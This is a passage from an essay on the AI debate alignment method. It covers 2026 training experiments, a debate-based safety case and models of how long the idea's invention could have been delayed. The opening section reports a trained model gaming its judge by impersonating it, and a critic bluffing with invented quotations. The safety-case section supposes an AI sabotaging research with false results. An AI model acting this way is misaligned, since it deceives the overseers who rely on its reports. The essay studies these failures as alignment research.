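Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of her solutions included comments in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the possible improvement. The gain was small, but it lasted, which matters more for tasks where nobody knows the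 right answers and so nobody can tell when to stop training.

The game worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

They also tried a judge that could not reason privately before answering. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming she had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. This is encouraging for the design but much less encouraging for the central claim, because both players found that bluster worked.

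In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only for that, but he improved slowly in this test, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics, and accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without debate training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved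 accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

Carro and colleagues returned to human judges, with 507 participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject.

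| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not quite. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 51% to 58%, could easily be chance. People who had read a debate did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study deliberately chose people with false beliefs, which makes this figure look worse than it would for ordinary judges, but it is still far below the 90% that Barnes and Christiano considered necessary in 2019.

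### Where debate stands in late 2026

Debate is still mainly a research programme. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for it mostly theoretical, with limited testing at scale. Google DeepMind trained a capable model in full in its experiment, but this was a research run. Arcadia Alignment expects AI companies to become more likely to train models with such methods, and worries that the models' persuasiveness will grow faster than their accuracy.

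The most detailed plan for using debate is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one at the UK AI Security Institute, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They considered an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument depends on four claims:

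- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
- The company can tolerate some mistakes.

Researchers can test the first claim by measuring how well the system plays. The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem, at least for the kind of work the system does, and on judges who don't keep making the same mistakes. The sketch mostly sets out what researchers would have to establish, and no company has a working version.

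Irving has since launched a research organisation called Resolution, originally named Sequent. A post title on his LessWrong page announces a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Resolution is pursuing several approaches to the safety of superintelligent systems, so the grant does not reflect confidence in debate alone.

### Would 2022 have been soon enough?

The case for the early start is mostly about theory. Researchers knew about evasion, ambiguity and obfuscated arguments before any language model could debate well enough to exhibit them. The problem of obfuscated arguments then took about five years to get even a partial answer. If everything had happened four years later, Barnes and Christiano would have described that problem in 2024 and the partial answer would have come in 2029, well after the first large training runs.

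A five-year delay in the theory is probably too pessimistic. By 2022 the field had more researchers, who could have studied human and machine debates at the same time. Some of the five years also passed with little work on the problem. A delay of one to three years seems more likely, though this is a guess.

The early start may also have helped indirectly, by prompting work on language models. Irving told AXRP in 2022 that he, Christiano and Amodei first took up language models at OpenAI because they wanted to try safety methods in which people and machines talk problems through. Amplification requires language too, so the debate proposal probably deserves only part of the credit. The early readers mattered as well, since Rohin Shah and Harri Edwards, who commented on the 2018 paper, worked on DeepMind's 2026 experiment.

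But the experiment needed very little of what people had learned in between. Its basic game has a solution, a critique and a verdict, without the structured rounds or cross-examination that came out of the human debates. A team that first heard of debate in 2022 could have designed it. The main practical problem was that the critic won by writing too much, which the researchers discovered by running the training. "AI safety via debate" had warned in 2018, in general terms, that people are biased judges, but nobody had worked out in advance how long a critique should be.

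Researchers also left undone some of the work that the early proposal made possible. The digit experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* added the comparison with a single adviser in 2026, although that comparison never needed a language model. In July 2022, Irving told AXRP that it was "still kind of early days" and that researchers had not reduced many of the major uncertainties. This is strong evidence that little practical progress depended on debate being proposed in 2018.

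If debate had been proposed in 2022, the training experiments would probably have been delayed by months at most, and the theory by longer. How much the delay to the theory matters depends on how often obfuscated arguments occur in practice. Nobody knows, because the experiments since the original work have been underpowered to detect them, as Irving has written. DeepMind's researchers could check the answers to their mathematics problems, so they could see when the judge was wrong. If an AI system hid a flaw in a long research report, they would have no known answer to check it against, and a company that had never heard of obfuscated arguments might take the critic's silence as proof that the report was sound.

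## Estimating the delay

Whether somebody else would have proposed debate by 2022 or only much later depends on how likely anyone else was to do so in a given year. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this delay, so the figures below are inferences from the cases in the earlier sections and from research on how often people make the same discovery independently.

### How often people make the same discovery

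In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention doesn't depend on a single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. By 1961 Merton had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery, according to the economist Carolyn Stein. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that only the discoveries made once needed a special explanation.

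These lists show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody counted all the discoveries that only one person made. It is also hard to decide what belongs on such a list. Michaël Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics attacked the 1922 paper for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea.

A long list of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue, and Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, takes the result as evidence that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But Simonton also worked on models in which multiples arise by chance. If each possible discovery has one finder on average, and the actual number varies by chance, then 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.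 There would be many multiples, even though more than a third of possible discoveries would never be made.

Researchers need a complete count of some kind of work to find the actual rate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are halfway through a project on average, the chance of being beaten to the result over a whole project is about 2.5%.

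Painter and colleagues studied the borrowing of ideas from other fields, which is closer to the case of debate. They looked for technical words that first appeared in evolutionary medicine papers between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers kept using. In 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2–3%, because some of those papers probably had the same author.

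Bikard searched biomedical papers for pairs that later authors kept citing together in the same brackets, and found 10,927 likely "idea twins". The collection is useful for studying why one twin succeeds and the other doesn't, but Clancy explains that it can't reliably show how often twins occur. The method only finds papers with enough citations, and nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers in the database have that many.

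The best data come from structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Two teams can therefore finish the same work without knowing about each other, and researchers can see both results afterwards. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. A team had a 3% chance of being scooped between submitting its paper and publishing it.

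Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put their chance of being scooped at 27%. These scientists greatly overestimated how close their rivals were, so a researcher's feeling that an idea is "in the air" deserves little weight, including in AI safety.

Major inventions look very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases (55%), several people had described or tried to build the invention, and in 72 of those (38% of the total), more than one person succeeded or came close. An earlier description counted only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, a physicist's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor counted, although he probably never built one.

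Under Potter's rule, Drexler's 2015 question about games between untrusted AI systems would probably count as a wish, whereas Christiano's dispute over the number of trees in North America has a mechanism. The four-part test makes nearly the same distinction by requiring an argument for honesty.

### Why these rates may not apply to debate

Clancy turns the scientific rates into waiting times. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. More people look for ideas that seem important, so he also tries 10% a year, which lowers that chance to 12%.

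The 2–3% may be too low as a yearly figure, because Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the two to six months between submission and publication. At a steady rate, that would be about 6% to 18% a year, which would make the median wait between four and 11 years. But this is an average over very different proteins. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, so someone else would have found some structures within months, while others might have taken decades.

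It's also risky to apply any of these figures to AI alignment in 2018. Structural biologists have a list of proteins whose shapes they want to know, and each has essentially one right answer. Alignment researchers had no similar list that included a game between AI systems that rewards honesty. There were also far fewer of them. Merton himself warned that a discovery may be "anything but inevitable" for some time if too few people work on the problem, and that nobody knows how many are enough.

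The inventions in Potter's study are an even less reliable guide, because he chose them for their lasting importance, which debate has not yet established. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter suspects that this risk is small, because his list includes some inventions of that kind and still has many multiples. To be sure, he would need to separate them from the inventions whose importance was clear from the start, which he considers very difficult.

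In 2018, almost nobody in computer science was looking for a way to supervise superhuman AI, but the few people working on alignment considered it one of their central problems. The chance that someone else would have proposed debate therefore depended mainly on how many people worked on alignment and how quickly others joined them.

### A model of the wait

In the simplest model, proposals occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of no proposal for t years is then e^(−rt), the average wait is 1/r years, and the median wait is about 0.69/r years.

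For comparison, we know of no rival proposal that passes the four-part test from the four years between Christiano's 2014 essay and the debate paper. If such proposals appeared at a rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−3), or 5%. By the usual statistical standard, this rules out higher rates, so the average wait was probably at least 16 months.

We know of no independent proposal of AI safety via debate, but old forum posts may still contain one. Even if none exists, the average wait could have been two years, ten years or a century.

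The years since 2018 add little evidence about the delay. If only 5% of potential inventors never heard of the published proposal, the eight years and five months since its publication provide about as much evidence as five more months without it, which raises the minimum average wait from 16 to 18 months.

The rate would have changed over time, however, because it depends on how many people are in a position to make the proposal and on each person's chance of making it. If 20 people each had a 0.5% chance per year, the total rate would be about 0.1 per year. Hiring more researchers would raise the rate. Language models good enough to argue would also raise it, by giving people an obvious way to try the idea.

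The table gives the median wait in years for different starting rates. These inputs are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

| Starting rate per year | Rate never grows | Doubles every four years | Doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Growth matters most when the starting rate is low. The median wait is four times as long in the first row as in the last if the rate is constant, but only about twice as long if the rate doubles every two years. Growth also makes very long waits unlikely. With a starting rate of 0.1, the wait has a 10% chance of exceeding 23 years if the rate is constant, but a 10% chance of exceeding only about six years if the rate doubles every two years.

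Merlin-Arthur classifiers appeared in June 2022, about four years after debate. If they are independent of debate and similar enough to count as a version of it, debate could hardly have been delayed by more than four years without its authors. Both conditions are doubtful, so the classifiers are only some evidence for a delay of around four years and weak evidence against a longer one.

The dispute protocols for blockchains came much faster, but their developers had money at stake and a much more exact problem.

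### Estimates for each absence

The estimates below start from May 2018. Each range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true delay, if the assumptions are right.

For the second and third rows, the calculation uses a four-in-five chance that the rate doubles every two years and a one-in-five chance that it never grows, because new researchers might have worked on other things. The starting rates are judgements based on the earlier cases.

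| Who is missing | Starting rate | Median delay | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | 0.6, without growth | About 1 year | 4 months to 3 years | Christiano would soon have connected self-play with his earlier schemes |
| Irving and Christiano | 0.15 | About 3 years | 1 to 5½ years | People who relied on human ratings would have needed help with harder tasks |
| All three | 0.075 | About 4½ years | 2 to 7½ years | The field would have kept growing without their work |

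Irving's absence would delay the proposal least because Christiano had already written down most of the parts. A rate of 0.6 a year is close to the highest that is consistent with four years in which nobody proposed debate, and Christiano himself went most of those years without proposing it. But AlphaGo Zero, which probably prompted the idea, came out only near the end of them. Someone who thinks the difficult part was Irving's view of criticism as a contest would use a lower rate, such as 0.2 a year, which gives a median delay of three and a half years.

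If Christiano had also been absent, nobody would have had amplification to improve. The most likely inventors would then have been people such as Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind. They might first have tried using one model to help a person check another, then noticed that the helper worked better when rewarded for finding mistakes. Five people with a 3% chance each would give a rate of 0.15.

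Removing Amodei halves the starting rate in this calculation. That may be too much, because there is little evidence about his part in developing debate. If his absence made no difference, the last two rows would be the same.

Without any of the authors, the median estimate for when debate would have been proposed is around the end of 2022, when language models could already write passable arguments. The calculation also gives about a one-in-eight chance that nobody would have proposed it by October 2026, almost entirely because of the possibility that the rate never grew.

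The wide definition gives much shorter delays because nobody would have needed a reason to expect honesty to win. If any network that judges another network's output counts, the delay is zero whoever is missing. If instead the criticism has to help a person judge an AI system's answer, plausible ranges are zero to one year without Irving, zero to two without Irving and Christiano, and zero to four without all three. These ranges assume that people would have tried this for ordinary engineering reasons once models could write useful criticisms.

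### Christiano on learning from human feedback

Christiano has discussed a similar counterfactual about RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he defended his 2017–2020 work on the technique against the charge that it had sped up AI development. He wrote that RLHF becomes more important over time, but it also becomes "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

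A critic in the discussion of that post replied that the work must then have been neutral at best, because other people would have done it anyway. Someone, apparently Christiano, answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. This answer holds for debate too, since a four-year delay could matter even if the idea was certain to appear eventually.

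The participants disagreed about whether RLHF was overdetermined. One commenter, siding with Christiano's defence, credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and the commenter thought he would "pretty obviously" have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and noted that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on AI capabilities to set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and included Amodei, so it can't count as independent.

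RLHF was probably more likely than debate to be invented by someone else. It makes chatbots easier to use, which helps companies sell them. Debate has no comparable commercial benefit so far, and most of the people who wanted it were worried about systems that did not yet exist. So even if Christiano was right that others would have developed RLHF, that doesn't show they would have developed debate. He also had a reason to favor his argument, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it did less harm by speeding up AI development.

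A participant in the discussion, again apparently Christiano, guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. That guess is about how much the release sped up advanced AI, not how long someone else would have taken to make a similar product. Likewise, a four-year delay to the debate proposal might have delayed the training experiments by only a few months.

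### Rare people or more people

These estimates reflect a disagreement about whether ideas like debate come from a few unusual people or from having enough people and good tools.

One reason to think debate depended on unusual people is that complexity theorists, economists and Buterin all had some parts of the idea, but none of them is known to have proposed it. Christiano was also involved in all three of Hubinger's major contenders. New people may not replace someone like him if each of them works on a different problem in a different way.

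Cold War mathematics is a larger example of the same thing. Clancy describes research by Borjas and Doran on the period when Soviet and American mathematicians could have little contact. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold, and the two made their subfields much stronger in the Soviet Union than in the United States. After the isolation ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The United States had plenty of good mathematicians, but they hadn't done the same work.

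The case that timing depended on the number of researchers and their tools is that before 2018 hardly anyone was working on the problem and language models couldn't argue. By 2022, researchers in other fields had designed several schemes with most of debate's parts. The major inventions in Potter's study also suggest that when a problem becomes pressing, many people try similar solutions because they have the same tools.

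Merton accepted that scientific genius exists, but held that a considerable number of less talented scientists would eventually rediscover, between them, what one genius had found. Suppose Christiano was worth 15 ordinary alignment researchers, and the field had 20 others and doubled every two years. It would have added 15 more in about 19 months. On this view, an exceptional person can be very valuable and still save the field only a year or two. But this assumes that the newcomers would be looking for the same kind of idea, and in a young field they might not be.

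Participants in the forum discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* looked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One answer explained why these are hard to identify. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity seems to have been far ahead of its time, since other scientists ignored it for decades. But several scientists then rediscovered his laws, so his work may have changed little. When a field accepts a discovery immediately, as with Einstein's and Claude Shannon's, it may have been ready to make the discovery itself.

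The quick response to debate suggests that researchers were at least ready to understand it. This is only weak evidence that somebody else was close to proposing it, because understanding a finished idea is easier than coming up with one, and many of the first people to work on debate knew the authors.

The fact that debate was proposed can't settle the disagreement. If 20 people could have proposed it, at a combined rate of 0.4 proposals a year, that rate could be split evenly, at 0.02 each. It could also be split unevenly, with the three authors contributing 0.12 each and the other 17 people sharing the remaining 0.04. The chance that somebody proposes debate within four years is 80% in both cases. Without the three authors, the median wait would be two years in the even case and 17 years in the uneven one. But we would see much the same paper in either case, since we single out these three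 people only because they wrote it.

Christiano's record is more informative, because it covers several ideas. If each of Hubinger's three leading schemes had come from one of the 20 people at random, the chance of the same person being behind all three would be one in 400. The schemes weren't really independent, since debate and recursive reward modeling both drew on amplification, and Christiano had worked on the problem for years. Still, his record is a reason to think the uneven world is closer to the truth, and it is why the estimate without all three authors uses a starting rate as low as 0.075.

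Growth in the field would have narrowed the gap between the two worlds. If the rates double every two years, the median wait falls from 17 years to five and a half in the uneven world, and from two years to one and a half in the even one. The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the field would have kept growing without these people. Amodei later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano's writing drew others into alignment research. If the field had grown half as fast without them, with a starting rate of 0.075 doubling every four years, the median delay would be about five and a half years.
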